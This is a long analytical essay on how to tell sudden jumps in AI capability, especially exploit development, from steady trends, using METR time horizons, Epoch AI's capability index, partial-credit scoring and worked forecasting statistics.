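Checking can also do harm when a false alarm leads the checker to change a correct step. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives a formula that includes this damage. Suppose a model gets 95% of steps right, and a checker catches 80% of its mistakes and repairs three-quarters of those. Reliability rises to 98% per step, which raises the whole attack's chance of success from 19% to 52%. If the checker also breaks 1% of the correct steps, that chance is only 38%. The paper predicts that checking matters most on long chains, but presents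 this as a hypothesis that its data do not cleanly test.

Retries also help less if the agent keeps failing in the same way. METR has models attempt the same task several times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that these attempts either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. So an agent that has failed a task once is more likely to fail it again than its average success rate suggests.

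Clustered mistakes can also raise the success rate of a long chain. Suppose an agent gets every step right in the half of its runs that start with a good plan, and 80% of steps right in the other half. It averages 90% per step, but it completes the 32-step attack in about half of its runs. If every run had the same 90% chance at each step, it would succeed in about 3%.

Recovering from mistakes may matter as much as avoiding them. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with invented numbers in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. An agent has a 3% chance of going wrong at each step, and once it has gone wrong, the mistake has a 5% chance per step of becoming fatal. If the agent never recovers, it has about a 10% chance of surviving 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, that chance rises to about 60%. Better recovery could therefore sharply increase success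 even if the agent went wrong just as often.

The evidence on how well agents recover from mistakes is mixed. Wang and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude analyse 95 failed runs by groups of agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents recover. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compared failed runs by an early version of GPT-4 with those of a later model, and found that the later model was much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them.

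One mistake can also make the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a false record of their earlier answers. The more wrong answers the record contained, the less accurate the models were at the hundredth turn, and larger models had the same problem. Asking ordinary models to write out their reasoning did not prevent this, but models trained to reason before each answer avoided it. The effect makes no difference in a strict chain, where the first mistake ends the attempt, but it makes recovery harder in tasks where an agent could still fix its mistakes.

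### How quickly does success fall with length?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, also tested the idea of a chain against METR's results and found that a very simple model fitted them well. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of a task, counted in human working time. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. The model also predicts an 80% time horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon. METR estimated a larger gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

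In February 2026, Ord changed his mind. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* describes how Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, which allows the failure rate to rise or fall during a task. The rate appeared to fall for every model.

This makes the rise in success more gradual. With a constant failure rate, the time horizon must double almost three times for success on tasks of a given length to rise from 20% to 80%, which takes about a year at METR's pace. With the curve Ord now prefers, it must double nearly five times, which takes about 20 months.

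But if some one-hour tasks are much harder than others, average success across them will rise gradually even if a model goes quickly from failing to passing each one. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows mathematically that METR's curves cannot establish that the failure rate falls as a model works through a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same curves. Zhao then used repeated attempts at the same tasks to separate the two explanations. For five leading models in METR's older data, the results suggested that the failure rate rises. However, Zhao's assumptions are hard to check, and in the newer data the finding disappears when the analysis includes only tasks that METR timed with human volunteers or contractors, rather than tasks whose times it estimated. It is therefore still unclear how quickly a model masters a single task.

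The uncertainty is greatest at high reliability. Ord points out that two curves fit METR's data about equally well but give estimates that differ by a factor of 20 for the length of task a model can complete 99% of the time. This matters more to a company that relies on an agent to defend its network than to an attacker who can tolerate many failures.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

A score can jump because of how researchers mark the answers. A well-known dispute about this followed *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei and colleagues, 2022), which defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have (quoted in *Emergence*, a 2025 overview of the idea in several sciences). Typically, models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then did much better. Examples included multi-step reasoning and some kinds of coding.

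In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that these jumps might result from how performance is measured. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, the jumps appeared on measures such as exact match, which gives no credit for a nearly right answer. On measures that give partial credit, such as the probability a model assigns to each correct token, performance improved smoothly and predictably.

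An answer with several digits is like a chain of steps, because every digit must be right. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and a model's chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 80% and then to 95%. Its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 3% to 33% and then to 77%. On a chart of correct answers, the ability would seem to appear suddenly, even though the model's accuracy on each digit had been improving all along.

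Researchers can use a smooth measure to forecast such abilities only if they find it in advance and know how it relates to the result they care about. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see whether a model's score followed predictably from how well it had learned to predict text in general. The score followed predictably on only 18 of them (39%).

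The other 61% followed five irregular patterns, only one of which was a sudden breakthrough. On some tasks, scores fell as models got better at predicting text, and on others they showed no trend. The pattern could also depend on details of the test. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, followed a clean trend in one study but rose and fell in another. The study with the clean trend used models with at most a billion parameters, so its results may not apply to today's largest systems.

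Later work hasn't settled how well emergent abilities can be predicted. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes research in which performance on simpler, related tasks helped predict an ability before it appeared. It concludes that emergent abilities are harder to predict than others but not entirely unpredictable. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that accuracy often follows simple trends in controlled experiments but frequently departs from them in realistic conditions. In January 2026, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* still called reliable prediction a challenge.

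### When all-or-nothing scores matter

Schaeffer and colleagues show that a jump in a score need not mean a jump in the underlying skill, but the jump still matters when the all-or-nothing score measures the result people care about. An exploit with one wrong memory address may crash the program instead of giving the attacker control of it, and a patch that blocks nine of the ten ways to reach a flaw leaves the attacker a way in. By contrast, if a student needs only a rough estimate, an answer with one wrong digit may be nearly as good as the right one, and the jump exists only in the marking.

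Partial credit is still more useful for forecasting, because it starts to rise earlier. A security agency that knew a model's success rate at each step of an attack could estimate when complete attacks would become likely.

The scale on a chart can also make steady improvement look like a jump. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each of METR's 228 tasks was for AI and compared this with how long the task took people. Difficulty hardly increased between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. A model therefore needs much less improvement to move its time horizon from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. A sudden rise between two and 30 minutes would be mainly an effect of the scale.

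### Averages that hide jumps

An average can have the opposite effect and make a series of jumps look smooth. The table shows ten hypothetical skills, each of which starts at a score of 10 and rises to 90 within one quarter.

| Quarter | Skill that rises from 10 to 90 | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 10 |
| 1 | Translation | 18 |
| 2 | Summarising | 26 |
| 3 | Arithmetic | 34 |
| 4 | Web research | 42 |
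| 5 | Describing images | 50 |
| 6 | Writing code | 58 |
| 7 | Finding software flaws | 66 |
| 8 | Writing exploits | 74 |
| 9 | Chemistry | 82 |
| 10 | Planning | 90 |

The average rises by eight points every quarter. A forecaster could predict it perfectly without knowing that exploits were coming in quarter 8. Ten skills that each improved by eight points a quarter would produce the same average, so you can't tell from the average whether individual skills are improving steadily or suddenly. The average would jump only if several skills rose sharply in the same quarter.

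Here the jumps are real, and the smoothness comes from the measure. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind paper. They describe general ability as a floor with spikes rising above it, and warn that people who track only the floor could miss a dangerous spike. They also think a higher floor makes such spikes more likely, because a complex attack needs several skills at once.

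To illustrate this, they compared two versions of Google's Gemini with human scores on two tests. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, the maths score rose by 0.3 standard deviations of human performance, while the visual reasoning score rose by 1.5, from below the human average to above it. The average of the two rose by 0.9, which matches neither test's gain. Two tests are too few to show how common such differences are.

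Nguyen and Fithian's finding about repeated attempts is some evidence that success on a single task can come suddenly. If a model nearly always passes or nearly always fails a given task, much of the rise in its average score comes from tasks switching from fail to pass. The finding doesn't show that whole skills switch in the same way, since a skill such as exploit development covers many tasks of different difficulty.

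### Concentrated training

A company can also put much more effort into one field than into others. One way is *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This is easiest when a program can check the results, because people then don't have to mark each attempt. Programs can check many hacking tasks, for example by testing whether the target crashed.

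Such training could produce a real jump in one skill while a general index barely moved. It might also have its own threshold, because the model needs some successes to learn from. By the formula for chains, a model that gets 80% of steps right would complete a 32-step attack about once in 1,000 attempts, while one that gets 90% right would complete it about 34 times in 1,000. A modest gain in general skill could therefore produce enough successes for training to improve the specific skill quickly. This is conjecture, and developers could avoid the threshold by rewarding single steps as well as complete attacks.

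In Sinha and colleagues' adding exercise, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that answered directly, failed at four steps. DeepSeek-R1, a version trained through reinforcement learning to reason before answering, managed more than 100. But R1 also wrote far more text for each answer, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training from the effect of writing more. Prompting ordinary models to write out their reasoning also helped considerably.

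Other evidence is indirect. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* cites research in which models that used similar amounts of computing power differed widely after their later stages of training. Morris and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards may make a model's skills more uneven, but they did not test this. A convincing test would give some copies of a model extra training in one field and compare them with copies that did not get it, both inside and outside that field.

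Even if the gain is real, a benchmark may exaggerate how useful it is. Benchmarks, like reinforcement learning, need checkable answers, so they tend to resemble the tasks on which reinforcement learning works best. Ord notes that programs could score every task in METR's original set. METR found that agents still struggled in messier settings, where they got little clear feedback or had to look for relevant information themselves.

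### Larger budgets and better agent software

Results can also jump when the model stays the same. When Lyptus Research gave GPT-5.3 Codex five times as many tokens, the model's time horizon more than tripled. A larger token budget can have this effect partly because it lets an agent repeat failed steps, check its work and go back when a plan fails.

How an agent uses the budget matters. In Sinha and colleagues' exercise, letting a model reason for longer greatly increased the number of steps it could complete, while taking the most common of many answers helped only a little. An attacker, however, doesn't need the most common attempt to work. If a program can tell which attempt worked, one success in a hundred may be enough, though repeated attempts won't help if they all fail for the same reason.

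The software around the model also affects whether it succeeds, by providing tools, filtering what the model sees and controlling when it tries again. Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns from what a model sees reduced its tendency to build on its own mistakes, while telling it to check its answers did not fully solve the problem. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment that corrupted messages between cooperating agents. The agents completed only about 3% of tasks when they worked in a sequence or a hierarchy, compared with 53% when they worked as equals and information could still get through by another route.

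Some apparent failures of a model are failures of this software. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one agent system, a content filter had stopped the agent in charge, and the software had then produced a final answer that no agent had written. Fixing that problem might raise the system's score without changing the model.

Even when a jump on a chart comes only from a larger budget or better software, the ability to complete the task may be real and dangerous. It was available earlier than the chart suggests to anyone willing to pay for enough tokens or build better software. As prices fall, the number of people who can afford the same attack may grow quickly, even if the best models don't improve.

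There is good evidence that budgets and software change results, but much less agreement about how much of recent progress they explain. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post about the faster growth of 2024 and 2025, considers reinforcement learning and larger budgets as possible causes. Ord has argued that larger budgets were the main cause, but Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, disagrees. If Ord is right, progress should soon return to its earlier rate, according to the post, presumably because budgets can't keep growing so fast. The post also estimates that reinforcement learning could not keep expanding at its recent pace for much more than a year. In both cases, the unusually fast growth could end without any change in the longer trend.

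## What evidence would tell a jump from a steady climb?

A larger budget, better agent software, all-or-nothing marking and a real gain in skill can all produce the same sharp rise on a chart. After a surprising result, people who expect jumps and people who expect steady growth can usually both find an explanation that suits them. Testing either view is therefore worthwhile only if its supporters say beforehand which results would count against it.

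### What each picture predicts

Suppose forecasters publish a range that should contain 95% of new results. If progress is steady, about one result in twenty will fall outside the range, above it about as often as below. Any apparent jump should also mostly disappear when testers give older models the same software and budget. If one model after another scored above the range under equal conditions, that would be evidence against steady progress.

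A prediction of a sudden jump needs to name a field and a deadline, or it can never be proved wrong. One testable prediction is that exploit development will be at least six months ahead of its trend by the end of 2027. People who predict a jump also need to say whether they expect the skill itself to jump or only its consequences.

| Evidence | Steady climb | Jump in skill | Threshold effect |
|---|---|---|---|
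| Partial-credit score | Within the forecast range | Well above the range | Within the forecast range |
| Complete attacks | Rise gradually | Rise suddenly | Rise suddenly |
| Older models with the new software and budget | Close most of any gap | Stay well behind | Come close on partial credit |
| Later models | Stay on the old line | Stay above the old line | Stay on the old line for partial credit |

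### The tests, strongest first

The best evidence is a forecast published before the model is tested, because nobody can then choose a curve to suit the result. The forecast should name the test, the budget, the date and a range of scores. AISI's February 2026 estimate of the doubling time came close. It predated AISI's tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and leaving out any single earlier model only moved it to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But the estimate was internal until AISI described it publicly in May, and AISI cautioned that its curve was not a prediction.

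*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, concludes that AGI forecasting has too few forecasts with known outcomes to judge how reliable its forecasters are. The review recommends using test questions that developers can't see in advance, and several indicators instead of one.

A backtest, which applies a forecasting method to old data, is a weaker substitute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) extended the trend in general capability from September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated capability over the following year. They chose that starting date with hindsight, because models trained to reason were about to appear. Anthropic ran a more systematic backtest for Mythos Preview. For each earlier release, it recalculated the trend from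 the data available at the time and checked whether the new model would have looked like a break from it. If most of them had, an apparent break at Mythos Preview would be weak evidence of a jump.

Partial-credit scores are the next best check. On ExploitBench, a test with 41 flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, a model can earn up to 16 points for an attack, one for each ability it demonstrates. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.6 points and produced two complete exploits, while Claude Mythos 5 averaged 10.8 points and produced 132. Complete exploits rose 66-fold, while partial credit roughly doubled. All-or-nothing marking explains much of that difference. Doubling is still a large gain, but two models are too few to show whether it was above trend.

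Testers can also rerun older models with the new agent software and the same budget. In an invented example, a developer announces that its new model scored 45 on a hacking test, up from 20 for the previous one.

| | Old software, small budget | New software, large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20 | 34 |
| New model | 27 | 45 |

The old model would have gained 14 of the announced 25 points from the new software and budget alone. The new model leads by 7 points under the old conditions and by 11 under the new ones, so it also makes better use of the extra budget. AISI sees this pattern in real models. Its cyber ranges allow up to 100 million tokens, and recent models benefit disproportionately from higher limits. A comparison at a single budget can understate or overstate a leap, so testers should report results for at least two budgets.

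Without reruns, the effect of higher spending can be mistaken for an increase in skill. Companies reported far more software flaws after getting access to Mythos Preview, but Epoch AI points out that they were also spending far more on looking for them.

The tasks must be hard enough to separate the strongest models. Ho and colleagues describe how a score depends on capability with an S-shaped curve:

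> score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty. If α is 1, one more unit of capability raises that score to 73%. A model that already scores 95% gains only three percentage points from the same increase, and a few faulty questions could hide a gain that small.

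Combining many tests in an index helps only if some of them are still hard. Anthropic found that most of its tests were too easy for Mythos Preview, which left the model's index score very uncertain. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. New, harder tests can be added, but their difficulty is hard to estimate until some models do well on them, and Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates it.

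Comparing a model's score in one field with its general score shows whether a jump is specific to that field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps each test's estimated difficulty fixed and recalculates the model's capability from the tests in one field. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. If a new model's cyber score is far above its general score, but each of its predecessors had two scores that were about equal, its cyber skill has probably jumped.

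Some gaps between a model's cyber and general scores reflect a pattern across one company's models and don't indicate a jump. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models did better on a coding test than expected from their general scores, and worse on a test of identifying where photographs were taken. It is therefore best to compare a new model with earlier ones from the same company. If general and cyber ability jump together, there is no gap, so this comparison misses the jump. Epoch AI also scales each field's index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so the comparison can reveal a single jump but can't show that one field is improving faster over the years.

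Results from later models can confirm whether a gain lasts and whether progress has become faster. They usually arrive too late to inform the first decisions about safeguards, but they provide a new test of a claim based on one striking score.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer releases one model a month for a year. Their scores on an index of hacking ability lie close to a line that starts at 52 and rises by two points a month. The scores' typical distance from the line, called the residual scatter, is two points. The line predicts a score of 76 for month 13, but that month's model scores 83.

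The gap of seven points is 3.5 times the scatter, but that comparison exaggerates how surprising it is. Twelve scattered points don't fix the line exactly, and small errors in its slope grow as it extends forward. The standard error of prediction includes this uncertainty:

> standard error = s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² ÷ Σ(x − x̄)²)

In the formula, s is the residual scatter, n is the number of earlier models, x₀ is the date of the new model, and x̄ is the average date of the earlier ones. The calculation then runs as follows:

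1. The average of months 1 to 12 is 6.5, and the squared distances of the twelve months from it add up to 143.
2. Month 13 is 6.5 months after the average, and 6.5² is 42.25.
3. The standard error is 2 × √(1 + 1/12 + 42.25/143) = 2 × √1.379, or about 2.35 points.
4. Dividing the gap by the standard error gives t = 7 ÷ 2.35, or about 3.0.
5. The line already uses two numbers, its slope and its starting level, so twelve models leave 10 degrees of freedom. With t at 3.0, p is about 0.014.

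So if the old trend still held, a gap of seven points or more in either direction would appear about once in 70 tries. The new score is outside the trend's 95% forecast range of 76 plus or minus 5.2 points.

Now suppose the developer measures ten fields, and hacking is the one that made the news. If the fields are independent, the chance that at least one looks this extreme is

> 1 − (1 − 0.014)¹⁰ ≈ 0.13

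or 13%. A result that looked like a one-in-70 event becomes closer to one in eight. If only upward surprises attract attention, the figure is about 7%. It is probably lower still in practice, because fields that share a general skill tend to move together. On the other hand, people look at these scores every month. With ten fields and twelve independent looks at each, the chance of at least one such surprise in a year would be about 81%.

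The simplest correction is to divide the usual 5% threshold by the number of fields. With ten fields, p must be below 0.005, which in this example requires a gap of about 8.4 points. A researcher who had named hacking as the field to watch before seeing any scores would not need the correction.

### What can go wrong

Real data are usually messier, and small samples are normal. With six earlier models instead of twelve and the same scatter, the standard error rises to 2.7 points and p to about 0.06, so the same seven-point gap no longer meets the usual 0.05 threshold. A comment on the essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's comparison of Mythos Preview with a trend line based on eight models.

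Models also come out at irregular intervals. If the thirteenth model came out in month 18 instead of month 13 and still beat the line by seven points, p would be about 0.03, because the line is less reliable so far ahead. Dates can also be ambiguous, since a company may finish a model months before releasing it. In this example the line rises two points a month, so dating a model two months earlier increases its lead over the line by four points.

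Epoch AI traces part of the argument over Mythos Preview to two checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. The early one was close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability and the April one was much stronger, so people who disagreed were sometimes discussing different systems. Two checkpoints of one model shouldn't count as two independent surprises, because they share most of their training. An analyst also shouldn't plot only the best checkpoint. If checkpoints scattered as widely as the models in the example, the best of three would score about 1.7 points higher than a typical one by luck alone.

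An analyst who chooses the curve after seeing the results can often find one that fits. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) shows this with METR's time horizons for 15 leading models. METR had fitted an exponential curve that explained 98% of the variation. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the same data and found that growth was fastest in June 2025. They also built a more complex model, whose projections stayed close to METR's until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

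Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them, and that their comparison with METR's curve isn't fair. Later results are a better test. AISI calculated in May 2026 that METR's 80% time horizon had been doubling about every four months since late 2024, even with Mythos Preview included. That is hard to reconcile with the simpler S-curve, which predicts that growth would have been slowing for almost a year by then.

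An analyst has similar freedom in choosing where a trend bends. Anthropic split its general index into an earlier and a later period and compared their rates of progress. The later rate was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on which of three models marked the split. Anthropic considered its choice of tests an even larger source of uncertainty.

A subtler mistake is to include the surprising model when fitting the trend line, which pulls the line towards that model. In the worked example, this would reduce the gap from 7 points to 5.1.

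### A step or a steeper slope?

Even if the thirteenth score is a real break, it can't show which kind. A step up of seven points fits it exactly. So does a rise in the rate of progress after month 12, from two points a month to nine. The score could also be a one-off, for instance because the developer spent unusually heavily on one model. These explanations predict different scores for the next three models:

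| Month | One-off | Step, then the old rate | Steeper slope, no step | Step, then double the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 83 | 83 | 83 | 83 |
| 14 | 78 | 85 | 92 | 87 |
| 15 | 80 | 87 | 101 | 91 |
| 16 | 82 | 89 | 110 | 95 |

The month 14 score alone may settle the easier cases. A score near 78 would suggest a one-off, and a score near 92 would suggest a much steeper slope. But 85 and 87 are too close to tell apart when scores typically differ from the line by two points.

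By month 16, the two remaining forecasts are six points apart. Even then, a standard test for a difference in slope would detect a real doubling of the rate only about half the time. With two more models, the test would very likely detect it. AI Impacts' rule of starting a new trend after two surprising results is a reasonable way to update a forecast quickly, but two results can't reliably show whether the new trend is steeper or only higher.

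The later models should also be tested without the one that attracted attention, because luck probably helped that model stand out. If months 14 to 16 average seven points above the old line, t is about 3.6 without month 13. Nobody chose the field because of those three scores, so this test needs no correction for the other nine fields.

Charts that show only record-breaking models can hide a return to the old trend. In the one-off column, the next three models score less than 83. Such a chart would leave them out, and its latest point would still be seven points above the line. Anthropic's comparison of slopes has this weakness. It uses only models that set a new record, so it leaves out Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which came out after Mythos Preview and landed on the old trend.

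Claude Mythos 5 set a record in June 2026. Anthropic found that it was about as far above the old trend line as Mythos Preview had been in April, and concluded that progress was not speeding up further. A single jump would produce this result, but a steeper climb could too. The essay's commenter quotes the old rate as 13.6 points a year. Doubling that rate would have added only about two extra points in two months, which is less than the uncertainty on Mythos 5's score of about four points in either direction.

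Ho and colleagues used simulations to test how quickly a change in the rate of progress can be detected. They generated artificial scores for dozens of models a year, made the rate suddenly double, and had a program search for the change. When noise was moderate and the speedup applied to every model, the program found the change within two or three months. With eight times as much noise, detection took about four times as long. But when the researchers simulated steady progress, the program reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average.

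With that error rate, an alarm by itself is weak evidence. Suppose the rate of progress doubles in one period out of ten, and the program catches 90% of those changes. It would raise a correct alarm in 9% of periods and a false one in about 34%, so about one alarm in five would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to decide what to investigate, alongside other evidence.

### A checklist for any claimed leap

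- Did anyone publish a forecast, with a range, before testing the model? If not, who drew the trend line, and how many models does it rest on?
- Did partial-credit scores leap as well, or only the number of complete successes?
- How do older models score with the same software and budget?
- Was the test still hard for the best models, or were they already near the maximum?
- How many fields could have produced this headline, and did anyone name this one beforehand?
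- Is the model's score in this field unusually high compared with its general score, and was the same true of the company's earlier models?
- Which version of the model did the testers use, and how did they date it?
- Where did the next three models land, including those that set no record?

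## How smoothly has general AI capability risen?

Such a checklist is easiest to apply to general ability. Epoch AI scores well over a hundred models on one scale and publishes a range in which it expects the next record to fall. On that scale, general ability has risen in almost a straight line since late 2024. Before then, it rose more slowly and less evenly.

### How Epoch AI builds its index

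The method starts with a table of models and their benchmark scores. Most of the cells are empty because few models have been tested on every benchmark. The version that Ho and colleagues published has 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible number. A program then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that make the S-shaped formula from the previous section fit the known scores most closely. If one model has scores on benchmarks A and B and another has scores on B and C, the program can use their results on B to compare all three benchmarks.

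The scale has no natural zero, because adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, according to its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. To give these numbers a meaning, Epoch AI also publishes the score that a model at each level should get on each benchmark.

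Ho and colleagues' formula explained about 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, though they acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model. The index also rises with METR's time horizon. By their conversion, the horizon doubles roughly every 4.5 ECI points, so a linear rise in the index corresponds to exponential growth in the length of tasks models can complete. A rise of 14 points a year would double the horizon about every four months.

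### From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI fits one trend line to the record-setting models without this training, which gained about 6 points a year, and another to the reasoning models, which have gained 14 points a year. The table compares some of the records with the trend line for that type of model.

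| Model | Release | ECI score | Epoch AI's line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 123.0 | +3.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 129.2 | −2.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 131.1 | −1.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 | +1.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.7 | +1.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 152.4 | −2.1 |
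| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 165.3 | +0.7 |

GPT-4 led the index for about a year, longer than any model since, and the frontier barely moved in that time, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Reasoning models have stayed much closer to their trend line. Of the 13 that set records up to June 2026, GPT-5 Pro was the furthest from the line, by the equivalent of less than two months of progress.

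Most of those small gaps are unsurprising, because Epoch AI fitted the line to the same 13 models. GPT-6 Astra is a better test, because Epoch AI downloaded the data for the line on 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI began releasing the model. For that date the line predicted 165.3, with a 90% range of 162 to 171. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the model's score as 166. The 0.7-point difference means little, because Epoch AI re-estimates the whole index as new results arrive, and another model's score rose by about a point between the two lists.

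The forecast for 1 January 2027 is 170, with a range of 166 to 176. A record above 176 by then would be a jump, while a record still at 166 would suggest a slowdown.

### A change of slope, a jump, or both?

Progress at the frontier sped up in 2024, but the date and shape of the change depend on which curves an analyst fits. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI covered 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. It fitted two connected straight lines to the data, testing 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The best fit placed the bend at 8 April 2024, when the rate rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5. To gauge the uncertainty, Epoch AI repeated the fit on random resamples of the data and estimated that the rate had risen by a factor of 1.3 to 3.1. Two lines outperformed a single line in 80% to 90% of resamples, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra flexibility.

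But this method can detect only a change in slope, not a sudden jump, because it fits two lines that must meet. A real jump in September 2024 could therefore appear as a bend some months earlier, which may be why the bend comes five months before the first reasoning models.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did not require the trend lines to meet. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and compared how well they predicted later results, mainly over the following six months. For the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of maths tests, the best fit was a pair of separate lines, in which reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast.

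Among the lines from September 2026, the reasoning line starts 4.7 points above the old one, a step equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. Two years later, the frontier was about 20 points above where the old line would have been. The initial step accounts for 4.7 of those points, and the steeper slope accounts for the rest.

Few people could have recognised the step when it happened. The first record by a reasoning model, o1-mini's 136.6, was still inside the old trend line's 90% range, which then reached almost 138. Three months later o1 scored 142.7, about 3.5 points above the top of the range by then. A forecaster in 2024 would have had data on fewer earlier models, so their range would have been wider.

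The exact shape is still uncertain, because several curves that bend smoothly upwards fit almost as well. The acceleration also isn't universal. A single straight line fitted best on WeirdML V2, a coding test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their training on such conditions. It also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect.

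The three measures that did speed up draw mainly on programming and maths, where software can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training. Progress on other kinds of work may have been slower than the "general" index suggests.

### METR's time horizon

METR's data also show faster growth since 2024. *METR Time Horizons* describes how METR runs each model about eight times on each task, then reads the 50% time horizon off a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the time people need for a task.

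In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. METR's January 2026 update, which added more long tasks, gave these doubling times:

- 196 days since 2019, or about 3.6-fold growth a year
- 131 days since 2023, or about 7-fold
- 89 days since 2024, or about 17-fold.

Any forecast therefore depends heavily on the starting year. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, which used METR's older tasks, dated the change to October 2024 and estimated a speedup of only 40%.

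The horizons of individual models are much less certain than a neat curve suggests. On the older tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 289 minutes, with a confidence range from 109 minutes to more than 20 hours. That range covers about 3.5 doublings, or fifteen months of progress at one doubling every 131 days, so it could hide even a jump equal to a year's progress.

In March 2026 METR revised its method, which cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12. The revision hardly affected the trend, since a 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or about six weeks of progress.

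By then METR was running out of long enough tasks. It estimated that an early version of Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The result can't show whether capability jumped. Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, had a horizon of about 12 hours, so if horizons kept doubling every 131 days, the next record should have been between 16 and 17 hours. The estimate for Mythos Preview fits that forecast, but it would also fit a true horizon of 60 hours.

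METR has continued to test new models. In November 2026 it was one of the outside groups that examined Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before release, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

### One curve or several?

METR's exponential curve may really be a series of separate advances, each of which eventually levels off. Ge and colleagues built this idea into the more complex of their two models. It has one S-curve for base models, before any training in reasoning, and another for the reasoning itself. The two multiply each other:

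> time horizon = a × base × (1 + b × reasoning)

Here "base" and "reasoning" each rise over time from near 0 towards 1, while a and b are constants the researchers estimate from the data. Suppose base models have levelled off at tasks of 20 minutes, and reasoning multiplies those 20 minutes by 3 in the first year, 9 in the second, 14 in the third and 15 in the fourth. The horizon would then be 60, 180, 280 and 300 minutes. After two years its growth would look exponential, even though the horizon was already approaching its limit.

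Ge and colleagues estimate from METR's data that base models improved fastest in November 2024 and that reasoning would improve fastest in June 2026. An S-curve of this kind is halfway to its ceiling when it is rising fastest. Reasoning's contribution could therefore at most double after June 2026, and the horizon would level off unless researchers made another breakthrough.

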